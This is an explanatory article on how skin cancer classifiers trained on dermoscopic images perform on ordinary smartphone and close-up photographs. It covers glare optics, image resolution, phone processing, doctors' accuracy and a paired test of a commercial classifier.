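# Skin lesion classifiers on dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs

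## What are dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs, and what is an acquisition shift?

A skin lesion classifier is a program that takes an image of a mark on the skin and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers, or a single score for the chance of cancer. It is mainly meant to detect melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, which arises in pigment cells, and two more common cancers, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Harmless growths can look much like these cancers, especially naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratoses (rough brown patches that many people develop with age). Patients are more likely to survive melanoma if it is found early. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) puts survival above 95 percent for early cases. *From Principles to Practice*, a talk by Kurtansky on running ISIC's image archive, gives a five-year survival of 35 percent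 once the cancer has reached distant lymph nodes.

Developers have trained most of these classifiers on dermoscopic images, which clinicians take through a magnifying, specially lit lens placed on the skin. Few people outside skin clinics own such a lens, but almost anyone can take a photograph with a phone. A phone classifier would be most useful where dermatologists are scarcest, so there is a strong incentive to use these classifiers on ordinary phone photographs, even though most were not trained on them.

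### Four kinds of image

A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture taken through a dermatoscope, a lens with its own light that suppresses glare from the skin surface to show structures beneath it. ISIC reports that expert dermatologists diagnose more accurately from these images than from standard photographs. The field of view is about 12 millimetres of skin (Parvathaneni, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *International Survey on Dermoscopic Image Management*). Dermatologists take most of these images, along with some general practitioners who specialise in skin cancer. Their equipment ranges from a hand-held lens on a camera to a fixed clinic system that stores images of each mole for comparison at the next visit.

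In smartphone dermoscopy, a dermoscopic lens clips onto a phone, which serves as the camera, so the result is still a dermoscopic image. Doctors use these attachments, and there are inexpensive versions for consumers. A classifier's good performance on these images does not show that it works on ordinary phone photographs, even though both are taken with a phone.

A close-up photograph is a picture of the lesion taken with any camera, without a dermatoscope. Many papers call it a clinical image. In a clinic, a doctor, nurse or photographer takes it for the patient's record, often with a dedicated camera and fairly even lighting.

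A smartphone photograph is a close-up taken with a phone and no added lens. A health worker may take it at an appointment, or a patient may take it at home. Most published phone images come from appointments. An exception is a batch of 260 that patients or their primary-care doctors sent in through an online portal, which is part of the 3,830 images in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues.

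### How a classifier learns, and what its score means

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The multipliers are called weights, and there are usually millions of them. To train the network, developers give it a batch of images with known diagnoses, use a formula called the loss to measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They go through the whole training set this way many times.

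*GAMF-Net* (Zhuo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone photographs, uses a typical method. It starts with ResNet18, an 18-layer network already trained to classify everyday pictures from ImageNet, a large general collection. Each skin photograph is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The network converts it to 512 numbers, and a final layer turns those into six raw scores, one per diagnosis. A standard formula, the softmax, then makes such scores positive and scales them to add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities.

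Zhuo and colleagues trained the network on three fifths of the patients, used another fifth to choose its best version and tested that version once on the last fifth. They did this five times, rotating the parts. No patient appeared in more than one part, because a network can otherwise score well by recognising a lesion it was trained on. Using images alone, the network chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 65 percent of the photographs.

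To see how researchers grade such scores, suppose a classifier gives ten lesions the scores below. A biopsy read under the microscope has settled each lesion's diagnosis, which is the reference standard.

| Lesion | Reference standard | Malignant? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Melanoma | Yes | 0.92 |
| B | Basal cell carcinoma | Yes | 0.81 |
| C | Naevus | No | 0.66 |
| D | Melanoma | Yes | 0.58 |
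| E | Seborrhoeic keratosis | No | 0.42 |
| F | Squamous cell carcinoma | Yes | 0.35 |
| G | Naevus | No | 0.30 |
| H | Naevus | No | 0.21 |
| I | Dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule) | No | 0.12 |
| J | Naevus | No | 0.05 |

The decision threshold is the score above which the classifier calls a lesion suspicious. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags lesions A to D, which include three of the four cancers, so sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions flagged, is 75 percent. It clears five of the six benign lesions, so specificity, the share of benign lesions cleared, is 83 percent. At a threshold of 0.33, it flags all four cancers but also flags lesion E, which is benign, and specificity falls to 67 percent. Lowering the threshold can always raise sensitivity while reducing specificity, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

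The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one. Four cancers and six benign lesions make 24 pairs, and the cancer scores higher in 21 of them, all except D and F against C, and F against E. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

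Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. About 80 percent of lesions that score about 0.8 should be malignant. Ten lesions are too few to check this properly, but their scores add up to 4.42, close to the true count of four cancers.

If a different camera halves every score, the order of the lesions stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the top score is now 0.46, so the classifier flags nothing at the old threshold, and sensitivity falls from 75 percent to zero. The scores now add up to 2.21, about half the number of cancers present. A study that reported only AUROC would miss this failure.

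### The public image collections

ISIC's archive is the largest public source. Kurtansky counts 549,575 public images in 53 datasets, and about 1.2 million images including those still under embargo. The public total overstates the number of dermoscopic images, because the archive also holds close-ups, wider views and other types. According to *M-IDoL* (2026), the dataset for ISIC's 2024 competition alone contains 401,059 crops from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body, each covering 15 by 15 millimetres. If the public total includes all of these crops, fewer than 150,000 images remain for dermoscopy and all other types.

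HAM10000 is the dermoscopic dataset that researchers have used most. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, assembled its 10,015 images from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The images were taken with several generations of equipment, from film slides shot with a Heine Dermaphot to digital images from DermLite devices and a MoleMax HD system. They show pigmented lesions in seven diagnostic groups. Pathology confirmed 53.3 percent of the cases. Many naevi were instead judged benign because they did not change over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. For a second large dermoscopic set, *BCN20000*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019) gathered 19,424 images taken at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona from 2010 to 2016. They included difficult cases, such as lesions on nails and lesions too large for the dermatoscope's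 opening.

The standard set of phone photographs is *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), which comes from a free skin-treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. It contains 2,298 images of 1,641 lesions from 1,373 patients, covering six diagnoses. Clinic teams took the photographs with various phones at appointments in 2018 and 2019. Biopsy confirmed every cancer, but most of the benign labels are based on agreement among senior dermatologists. The team left the colours and lighting as the phones recorded them but deleted pictures too poor to show the lesion, so the set doesn't represent the worst photographs patients take themselves.

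Other public photograph collections are small or have uncertain labels. *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) lists MED-NODE, with 170 images of melanomas and naevi, and SD-198, with 6,584 images in 198 categories from a dermatology website. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes Stanford University's Diverse Dermatology Images, which has 656 photographs from 570 patients, pathology-based labels and a deliberately varied range of skin tones.

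Two collections hold paired images, which show the same lesion photographed in two ways. Derm7pt, which Simon Fraser University distributes as the *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, is named after a checklist of seven visual signs of malignancy. Its material comes from a teaching atlas and covers 1,011 cases, each with a close-up and a dermoscopic image, according to *Predicting the clinical management of skin lesions using deep learning* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2021). MILK10k is newer and larger, with one image of each kind for 5,240 lesions from Austria, Turkey, Australia, the United States and North Macedonia, according to ISIC's *MILK10k* page. Its diagnoses fall into 11 broad categories, and 95.7 percent of the diagnoses are based on a biopsy or excision. Outside teams can test their classifiers on a separate benchmark of 479 lesions whose diagnoses are hidden.

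### Why dermoscopic images came to dominate training

The HAM10000 dermoscopic images had accumulated over 20 years at specialist clinics, which photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope to watch for change and keep pathology reports for the ones they remove. The clinics' files also held close-ups and wider views, which Tschandl and colleagues removed because they wanted a purely dermoscopic set. They sorted 1,501 files by hand into overviews, close-ups and dermoscopy, and trained a network on them that distinguished the three types with 98.68 percent accuracy on files it had not seen. This suggests that a network can easily learn to tell a dermoscopic image from a close-up.

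Privacy also helped. A 12-millimetre circle of skin does not identify anyone, so Parvathaneni and colleagues state that dermoscopic images need no consent for sharing, whereas a photograph of a growth on the nose may show most of a face. Doctors seem less sure of their legal position. In the same survey of 228 responses, legal worries were the most common barrier to sharing images with ISIC, at 43 percent of answers, and 87 percent of those asked did not know the archive.

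Competitions then brought the dermoscopic datasets to a wider audience. ISIC has run yearly contests since 2016, each with images, labels and a ranking, and the training set grew from 900 images in the first contest to 33,126 in 2020. There was nothing comparable for photographs. Pacheco and colleagues wrote that most diagnostic systems handled only dermoscopy because few photographs were public, and they noted that the large phone collection behind the SkinVision app was private. Most academic groups, unlike companies and hospitals, had no photographs of their own to train on. ISIC used dermoscopic images in its contest until 2024, when it switched to crops from whole-body photographs. It likens these crops to close-up smartphone photos, but they are similar in image quality, not in how they are taken, since whole-body cameras work under standard conditions and hand-held phones do not.

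### Acquisition shift and case-mix shift

A classifier's test score is a guide to its later performance only if the later images resemble the test images. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019, published in *Nature Communications* in 2020), Castro, Walker and Glocker describe the ways this condition can fail. If x is the image and y is the diagnosis, p(y) describes how common each diagnosis is, and p(x given y) describes how images vary among lesions with the same diagnosis.

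An acquisition shift is a change in how images are taken, so that the same lesion yields a different image. It changes p(x given y). A case-mix shift is a change in which patients and diagnoses appear, whatever the camera. It changes p(y), or the kinds of lesion within a class: a hospital may see thick, advanced melanomas where a screening clinic sees thin, early ones. This second sort of case-mix shift also alters p(x given y), since advanced melanomas look different. To keep it apart from a change of camera, Castro and colleagues add a third quantity, z, for the physical lesion that nobody observes directly. With z in place, the joint distribution of images and diagnoses splits into factors:

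p(x, y) = p(y) × Σ p(z given y) × p(x given z), with the sum running over all possible lesions z.

Castro and colleagues call a change in p(y) prevalence shift, a change in p(z given y) manifestation shift and a change in p(x given z) acquisition shift. Case-mix shift combines the first two. The formula assumes that the disease causes the appearance, which holds when the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, because editing the picture would not alter the pathologist's report. It fits less well when the label is a doctor's judgement of the image. A different group of doctors might then label the same picture differently, and Castro and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, annotation shift. They also warn that doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset labelled entirely by biopsy does not represent all the moles people have.

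These shifts cause different problems. Suppose the ten-lesion classifier, with its sensitivity of 75 percent and specificity of 83 percent, is used in a population where 1 percent of lesions are malignant. Among 1,200 lesions, it flags 9 of the 12 cancers and 198 of the 1,188 benign lesions. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but only about 4 percent of flagged lesions are now cancers, compared with three in four before. If developers know the new p(y), they can correct the scores for it. They cannot make the same correction for manifestation shift without strong assumptions, and acquisition shift requires changes to the images or the network.

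*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence, so it can be hard to tell from the scores alone which has happened. If average scores fall after a classifier reaches a new clinic, the cause may be a new camera or fewer cancers. Recalibrating for fewer cancers when the camera is the cause would make the scores less accurate.

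The public datasets thoroughly mix the two shifts. The counts below come from Tschandl and colleagues, Pacheco and colleagues and, for 4,192 of the MILK10k lesions, *JI-ADF* (2026).

| Diagnosis | HAM10000 (dermoscopic) | PAD-UFES-20 (smartphone) | MILK10k (paired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 6,705 (67%) | 244 (11%) | 597 (14%) |
| Melanoma | 1,113 (11%) | 52 (2%) | 360 (9%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 (5%) | 845 (37%) | 2,017 (48%) |
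| All others | 1,683 (17%) | 1,157 (50%) | 1,218 (29%) |

When a developer trains a classifier on HAM10000 and tests it on PAD-UFES-20, the device changes from a dermatoscope to a phone, but the lesions and patients change too. HAM10000 is made up mostly of moles, which are rare in PAD-UFES-20. Its patients came from a Viennese referral clinic and a Queensland practice, while those in PAD-UFES-20 are Brazilian farm workers with an average age of about 60. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of any loss in accuracy is due to the phone. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) found the same problem when it compared skin images from US clinics with images from Australia and New Zealand, because technology and population both differed. The problem remains even when all the images are of one kind. *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets* (2023)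 grouped ISIC images by place of acquisition, body site and patient age, and found measurable shifts between most of the groups.

Paired images show the same lesion, so they share the same y and z, and any difference between their scores must come from how each picture was taken. Derm7pt and MILK10k are valuable because they contain such pairs, but their photographs are clinical close-ups. A loss of accuracy measured on them therefore applies to close-ups in general, and accuracy on photographs that patients take with their phones could be higher or lower.

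## What does a smartphone photograph lose that dermoscopy records?

Some of the light that reaches a camera from the skin has bounced off the surface and appears as glare. The rest has entered the skin, scattered and come back out, and only this light carries the colours of the pigment and blood inside a lesion. A dermatoscope removes most of the glare, while a smartphone photograph records both kinds of light mixed together.

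### How a dermatoscope removes glare

Light partly reflects wherever it crosses between two materials that slow it by different amounts. The refractive index measures this slowing. Air has an index of 1, and *Human Skin Models in Biophotonics* gives about 1.5 for the oily film on the skin. For light that arrives head-on, *Towards Development of Specular Reflection Vascular Imaging* gives the formula

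R = (n − 1)² / (n + 1)²

where R is the share of light reflected and n is the ratio of the two indices. With n at 1.5, R is 0.25 divided by 6.25, or 4 percent. The typical range for real skin is 4 to 7 percent.

That small share can still hide a lot, because dark lesions return little light from within. Suppose a patch of pigment returns 5 percent of the light and the skin beside it returns 10 percent, so the skin looks twice as bright. If glare adds 4 percent to both, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6. Glare is also uneven, because even smooth-looking skin has a fine roughness that reflects light at many angles, creating bright hot spots where the angles line up with the camera. If a hot spot reaches the brightest value the camera can store, the file doesn't record the colour underneath.

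*Generation of skin tone and pigmented region-modified images* describes how melanin, the brown pigment in skin, and haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorb part of the light that enters the skin. Collagen and elastin fibres scatter the rest, and some of the scattered light leaves through the surface.

The older way to remove glare is to place a glass plate on the skin with a film of liquid underneath. Water has an index of about 1.33, so replacing the air against the skin with water lowers n from 1.5 to about 1.13, and the formula gives a reflection of roughly 0.4 percent, a tenth of the earlier figure. The upper face of the glass still reflects light, but it is flat, so angled lamps send the reflection away from the lens. The liquid also makes the stratum corneum, the outermost layer of dead cells, more transparent. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* favours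 ultrasound gel, partly because it works on warty moles with deep pits and partly because the doctor can press more lightly and see the blood vessels better.

The other method uses polarised light. A polarising filter passes only light waves that vibrate in one orientation. A polarised dermatoscope has one filter over its lamps and another, turned by 90 degrees, over its lens. Glare keeps the orientation that the first filter gave it, so the second filter blocks it. Light that goes deep into the skin scatters many times and loses its orientation, so about half of it passes through to the camera. *Spectral imaging of normal, hydrated, and desiccated porcine skin using polarized light* explains that light scattered only once or a few times near the surface keeps part of its orientation, so crossed filters also remove some light from the top layers of skin.

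This method needs no fluid or contact with the skin. The device in *High-resolution imaging system for integration into intelligent noncontact total body scanner* consists mainly of a camera, an adjustable lens, a ring of ten LEDs behind polarising film, and a crossed filter in the camera's path.

### The structures that appear

With the glare gone, doctors can look for structures with standard names. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists the pigment network, globules, streaks, dots, vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. The pigment network is a brown mesh that follows the folds where the epidermis, the outer part of the skin, meets the dermis below. Dots and globules are small clumps of pigment or pigment cells. Colour gives a clue to depth. Melanin near the surface looks black or brown, while deeper melanin looks grey or blue because the tissue above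 it scatters more blue light than red back to the viewer.

The structures visible in dermoscopy help to separate cancers from harmless growths. Pham and colleagues describe a systematic review of 22,796 lesions in which shiny white structures and pseudopods (finger-like projections at the edge of a lesion) were highly specific for melanoma. Irregular pigmentation and a blue-white veil over part of the lesion were more sensitive but less specific. Typical signs of basal cell carcinoma include branching vessels and blue-grey oval nests. None of these signs appears in every case, so doctors usually judge them together.

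Contact fluid and crossed polarisers produce different images. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* recommends unpolarised light for features near the surface, such as the small white cysts of seborrhoeic keratoses, and polarised light for vessels and collagen. Some signs, including shiny white streaks, appear only under crossed polarisers.

Smartphone dermoscopy can also lose structures through the choice of dermatoscope alone. Pietkiewicz, Koper and colleagues (2026), in *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, photographed 61 lesions with one iPhone 6 through four to seven dermatoscopes. Twenty doctors rated how clearly a given structure showed, from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up 70 percent of the total for the weakest device and 17 percent for the strongest. The doctors knew which structure to look for and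 made no diagnoses, so the study does not show whether the weaker device leads to missed cancers.

### What a photograph shows instead

The pattern of glare on skin follows the shape of the surface, so a photograph can show scale, crust, fine skin lines and the shiny raised edge of some basal cell carcinomas. Crossed polarisers suppress much of this detail. *Quantitative Assessment of Hyperpigmentation Changes in Human Skin after Microneedle Mesotherapy* reports that its cross-polarised photographs showed the deeper skin better but lost some information about surface shape.

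A photograph also shows the surrounding skin. It may show sun damage, the part of the body, and whether a mole looks different from its neighbours, a warning sign that a dermoscope's 2-centimetre view usually leaves out. The wider view also includes hair, clothing and background objects that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Lighting is the larger difficulty, because a dermatoscope has its own lamp at a fixed distance and shuts out most of the room's light, whereas a phone usually depends on the available light. A lamp to one side throws a shadow across a raised lesion, and in a small image the dark half can look like uneven pigment. Lamps also differ in colour. In each of the three colour channels, the sensor records roughly the product of the lamp's output, the share of light that the skin returns and the sensor's sensitivity. Reddish skin under a neutral lamp can therefore give the same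 pixel values as paler skin under a reddish lamp.

### How framing changes the size of a lesion

Most classifiers take small images. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer pro, a market-approved program that resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels before classifying it. They cropped their close-ups first. Shrinking an uncropped photograph to that size can remove most of the lesion's detail.

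The figures below estimate this loss for a lesion 6 millimetres wide and a phone that produces images 4,000 pixels wide. They come from dividing the image's width in pixels by the width of skin it covers in millimetres. I assume that the frame covers 20 centimetres of skin from 15 centimetres away and 40 centimetres from 30 centimetres away, which is roughly the angle of a phone's standard rear camera. I also assume that the skin is flat, the camera faces it squarely and the focus is perfect. For the dermoscopic image, the same phone is used with a lens that covers 2 centimetres of skin.

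| Image | Width of skin covered | Pixels per mm as stored | Pixels per mm at 299 pixels wide | Width of the 6 mm lesion at 299 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at 15 cm, whole frame | 200 mm | 20 | 1.5 | 9 pixels |
| Phone at 30 cm, whole frame | 400 mm | 10 | 0.75 | 4.5 pixels |
| Phone at 15 cm, cropped to 2 cm | 20 mm | 20 | 15 | 90 pixels |
| Dermoscopic image | 20 mm | 200 | 15 | 90 pixels |

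With the 12-millimetre field that Parvathaneni and colleagues report, the lesion would be about 150 pixels wide, at least ten times its 9-pixel width in the uncropped photograph. At 9 pixels, the photograph can show that a spot is dark and roughly round, but not that it has a ragged border or several shades of brown. Squeezing a rectangular photograph into a square also distorts it. If the frame is 3,000 pixels tall, a round lesion comes out 9 pixels wide and 12 tall.

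Cropping the photograph solves most of this problem. A 2-centimetre square cut from a photograph taken at 15 centimetres is 400 pixels wide, and when it is shrunk to 299 pixels, the lesion is 90 pixels wide, as in the dermoscopic image. From 30 centimetres, the same square is only 200 pixels wide, so the program has to enlarge it, and the lesion's 90 pixels contain no more detail than the 60 that the phone recorded. Poor focus and movement reduce the detail further. At 15 centimetres, a hand movement that shifts the view by a tenth of a millimetre during the exposure smears each point over two pixels.

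A sharper crop or a phone with more pixels would not show the structures below the surface, because glare and the cloudy outer layer of skin would still obscure them. Applying liquid to the skin makes that layer more transparent.

### What the phone's software changes

A phone alters its sensor's measurements of light before storing a photograph. *Generation of skin tone and pigmented region-modified images* describes the basic colour steps, in which the camera's processor converts its own red, green and blue values into a standard colour space and then into the red, green and blue values that screens use. Phones add further processing, which varies between models and often between pictures.

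Automatic white balance is meant to remove the colour cast of the lamp. The simplest method assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey and scales each channel until they do. If skin fills the frame, with average values of 180 for red, 130 for green and 110 for blue, the overall average is 140. The method then multiplies red by 0.78 and blue by 1.27, which turns the skin grey. Phones use better methods, but a frame full of skin still provides little evidence of the lamp's colour. The recorded colour of a mole can therefore change when the user moves closer, even under the same lamp.

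Sharpening increases contrast at edges, so it can make the border of a mole, which doctors use as evidence, look crisp when it is soft and leave a thin pale halo around it. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards much of the fine variation within each. In the example above, one block covers 0.4 millimetres of skin in the photograph from 15 centimetres and 0.04 millimetres in the dermoscopic image, so the same compression does more damage to the photograph. Many phones also combine several exposures, brighten shadows, darken highlights and smooth away noise. Smoothing can remove fine skin texture.

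Researchers can limit some of these changes. Pietkiewicz and colleagues locked focus and exposure before each shot to keep brightness and white balance from shifting, and switched off the mode that merges exposures. Patients who photograph a mole at home are unlikely to do the same. The changes matter because, as Vollmer and colleagues point out, the usual type of network can be sensitive to small alterations that people barely notice.

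### How much doctors lose without a dermatoscope

Many doctors can read both kinds of image, so their accuracy helps show how much these differences matter for diagnosis. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, compiled the largest body of evidence in *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin*, a 2018 review of 104 studies. At a fixed specificity of 80 percent, doctors examining patients in person detected 92 percent of melanomas with a dermatoscope and 76 percent by eye. Among 1,000 suspicious lesions that include 120 melanomas, they would find 110 melanomas with a dermatoscope and 91 by eye, with 176 false alarms either way.

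The loss was larger when doctors had only pictures. They detected 81 percent of melanomas from dermoscopic images and 47 percent from ordinary photographs. This comparison is more relevant to a classifier, which also has only the image. The figure for photographs is less certain because it rests on 11 evaluations with 305 melanomas, against 60 evaluations with 2,851 melanomas for dermoscopic images. The two groups of doctors were therefore largely judging different lesions, which may explain some of the gap. Cochrane also estimated the percentages from curves fitted to many studies, nearly all of them from referral clinics, and its search ended in August 2016.

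A photograph also loses evidence that a doctor can gather without a dermatoscope. In a companion Cochrane review, *How accurate is visual inspection of skin lesions with the naked eye*, doctors were much more accurate in person than from images. Their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of flagging a melanoma divided by the odds of flagging a benign lesion, was 8.5 times as high in person. The confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 25, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A doctor in the room can touch the lesion, look at it from several angles and ask whether it has changed.

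The pattern is similar for basal cell carcinoma. Klein, Sivesind and Dellavalle (2024), in *From the Cochrane Library*, summarise a third Cochrane review. At 80 percent specificity, in-person diagnosis had a sensitivity of 93 percent with dermoscopy and 79 percent without it. Klein and colleagues call the results suggestive because the studies varied widely and many had weak methods. The review had too few data on squamous cell carcinoma to compare diagnosis with and without dermoscopy.

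*Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* (Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) pooled 100 studies and grouped doctors by training. Its melanoma figures combine in-person examinations with readings of images.

| Doctors | Without dermoscopy: sensitivity / specificity | With dermoscopy: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 76.9% / 89.1% | 85.7% / 81.3% |
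| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.3% / 66.2% | 78.0% / 69.5% |
| Primary care doctors | 37.5% / 84.6% | 49.5% / 91.3% |

Chen and colleagues also report that experienced dermatologists had 5.7 times higher odds of a correct melanoma diagnosis with dermoscopy. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where their sensitivity is 9 points higher with dermoscopy and their specificity 8 points lower. Those figures give a diagnostic odds ratio of about 27 without dermoscopy and 26 with it. The 5.7 probably comes from a different comparison within the data, and the pooled sensitivities and specificities may mix studies with different lesions and thresholds. Cochrane's comparison at a fixed specificity is easier to interpret.

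The benefit of dermoscopy depends on training. Inexperienced dermatologists gained almost nothing from it in these figures. The images showed the structures, but these doctors had not learned to use them. Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019) caution in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care* that clinicians without training may do no better with a dermatoscope than by eye.

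### Missing information and model mismatch

The same distinction applies to classifiers. Information is missing when a melanoma and a naevus differ only in the pigment network and glare hides it, making their photographs identical. Any classifier must then give both the same score, and more training will not help. Model mismatch occurs when the photograph shows a clear difference, but a classifier trained on dermoscopic images fails to use it because it responds to the glare or the colour cast instead.

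When a classifier moves from dermoscopic images to photographs of the same lesions, its loss can be split between the two. Write A(dermoscopic) and A(photograph) for its AUROC on each kind of image, and A* for the best AUROC that any classifier could reach on those photographs:

A(dermoscopic) − A(photograph) = [A(dermoscopic) − A*] + [A* − A(photograph)]

The first bracket reflects missing information and the second reflects mismatch, so retraining can reduce only the second. The split is approximate because the classifier may not fully use the dermoscopic images either, and because photographs contain some evidence about surface and surroundings that dermoscopic images lack.

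Nobody can measure A* directly, but doctors' accuracy on the same photographs gives a minimum. If doctors are more accurate than the classifier, the photographs contain information that the classifier is missing. If the two are equally accurate, the remaining gap may come from information missing from the photographs or from clues that both overlook. Vollmer and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a network trained only on dermoscopic images did about as well as 145 dermatologists on 100 close-ups of melanomas and naevi. The mismatch between training and test images does not seem to have put that network behind the doctors. Cochrane's drop from 81 to 47 percent also suggests that much of the evidence for melanoma is missing from photographs, though a network might find clues in them that doctors do not use.

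Part of the mismatch can be a simple shift in the scores. Moleanalyzer pro gave close-ups lower scores than dermoscopic images of the same lesions, so fewer cancers passed its threshold of 0.5. When Vollmer and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.31, they recovered about a third of the lost sensitivity but lost about 5 points of specificity. They appear to have chosen the new threshold on the same images, which would make the result look better than it is. The rest of the lost sensitivity could be due to missing information or a deeper mismatch, and changing the threshold cannot show which. Vollmer and colleagues lean towards missing information and call close-ups "feature-poor", but they also expect that further training on close-ups could recover some of the loss.

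In a third situation, the stored photograph contains the evidence but the classifier's input does not, because the whole frame was shrunk. Cropping the original file around the lesion fixes this without retraining. If the phone never recorded a structure, the only remedy is more evidence, such as a picture taken through a clip-on dermoscopic lens, the patient's age, or whether the mole has changed. Software that redraws a photograph in the style of a dermoscopic image adds no evidence about the lesion, because any pigment network it draws is a guess based on other people's lesions.

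## How much accuracy does a dermoscopy-trained classifier lose on ordinary photographs?

The most direct way to measure the loss is to test one trained classifier on dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs of the same lesions. Vollmer and colleagues did this with Moleanalyzer pro, a program from the German company FotoFinder. It flagged 88 percent of the cancers in dermoscopic images and 61 percent of the same cancers in close-up photographs. This result and the earlier one, in which a dermoscopy-trained network matched 145 dermatologists on photographs, can both be right, because the earlier experiment compared a network with dermatologists, not its performance on two kinds of image.

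### The paired test

Moleanalyzer pro was trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, 100,021 of benign lesions and 29,466 of malignant ones. It scores each image from 0 to 1, with a decision threshold of 0.5. Vollmer and colleagues selected 350 lesions from the 2014 to 2024 files of Heidelberg's university skin clinic, none of them from the training set. The clinic had taken both a dermoscopic image and an ordinary close-up of each lesion during routine care, using a single-lens reflex camera for most of the close-ups.

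The sample contained 195 malignant or premalignant lesions and 155 benign ones. Pathology confirmed 321 of the 350 diagnoses, or 91.7 percent (the paper's abstract gives 89.4 percent, which doesn't match the counts). For the rest, three specialists agreed on the diagnosis, and the benign lesions among them showed no worrying signs for at least two years afterwards.

| | Dermoscopic images | Close-up photographs |
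|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions flagged (sensitivity) | 172 of 195 (88.2%) | 118 of 195 (60.5%) |
| Benign lesions cleared (specificity) | 107 of 155 (69.0%) | 123 of 155 (79.4%) |
| All lesions classified correctly | 279 of 350 (79.7%) | 241 of 350 (68.9%) |
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.780 |

The program missed 54 more cancers in the close-up photographs than in the dermoscopic images, and it raised 16 fewer false alarms. The fall in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart, at 82.9 to 92.0 percent for dermoscopic images and 53.5 to 67.1 percent for photographs.

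The AUROC values are less certain than the paper suggests. Its interval for dermoscopic images, 0.860 to 0.873, is too narrow for 350 lesions. A standard formula gives intervals of about 0.83 to 0.90 for dermoscopic images and 0.73 to 0.83 for close-ups. The difference is still well supported, since both values come from the same lesions and the paper's test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.003.

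Because every lesion appears twice, the results can also be counted lesion by lesion.

| | Close-up classified correctly | Close-up classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic image classified correctly | 203 | 76 |
| Dermoscopic image classified wrongly | 38 | 33 |

The program classified 114 of the 350 lesions, about a third, differently in the photograph than in the dermoscopic image. Most of these changes were from right to wrong, but 38 lesions were classified correctly only in the photograph. Based on the totals, at least 16 of those 38 were benign lesions that the program had called malignant in the dermoscopic image. The study did not include a second dermoscopic image of each lesion, so it can't show how many classifications would have changed between two images of the same kind.

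### Which cancers the program missed

| Type of malignant or premalignant lesion | Number | Missed in dermoscopic images | Missed in close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 106 | 8 | 38 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 35 | 1 | 13 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen disease (early changes that can become squamous cell carcinoma) | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other malignant lesions | 33 | 10 | 18 |

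Melanoma accounts for 30 of the 54 extra misses. Of the 18 early melanomas, which had not yet grown below the epidermis, the program missed 8 in close-ups and 3 in dermoscopic images. In close-ups it also missed 3 of the 11 nodular melanomas, which form a raised lump, and 11 of the 25 superficial spreading melanomas, which grow outwards across the skin first. It had flagged every lesion of both types in the dermoscopic images.

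The misses in the last row of the table have a different cause. All 10 in dermoscopic images were skin metastases of melanoma, and the program also missed 10 metastases in the close-ups. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the training images contained too few of these rare lesions, which would be a problem with any camera. Leaving out the row changes the loss very little, with sensitivity for the other 162 lesions falling from 92 percent in dermoscopic images to 64 percent in close-ups.

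The false alarms were mainly harmless lesions that look suspicious through a dermatoscope. In dermoscopic images, the program classified 13 of 27 benign blood vessel growths and 17 of 77 naevi as malignant. In close-ups, it classified 10 of the naevi as malignant.

### Lowered scores and worse ranking

Halving every score in the earlier ten-lesion example did not change the ranking, so a lower threshold would have restored the original accuracy. If photographs cause more benign lesions to score above cancers, no threshold can restore it.

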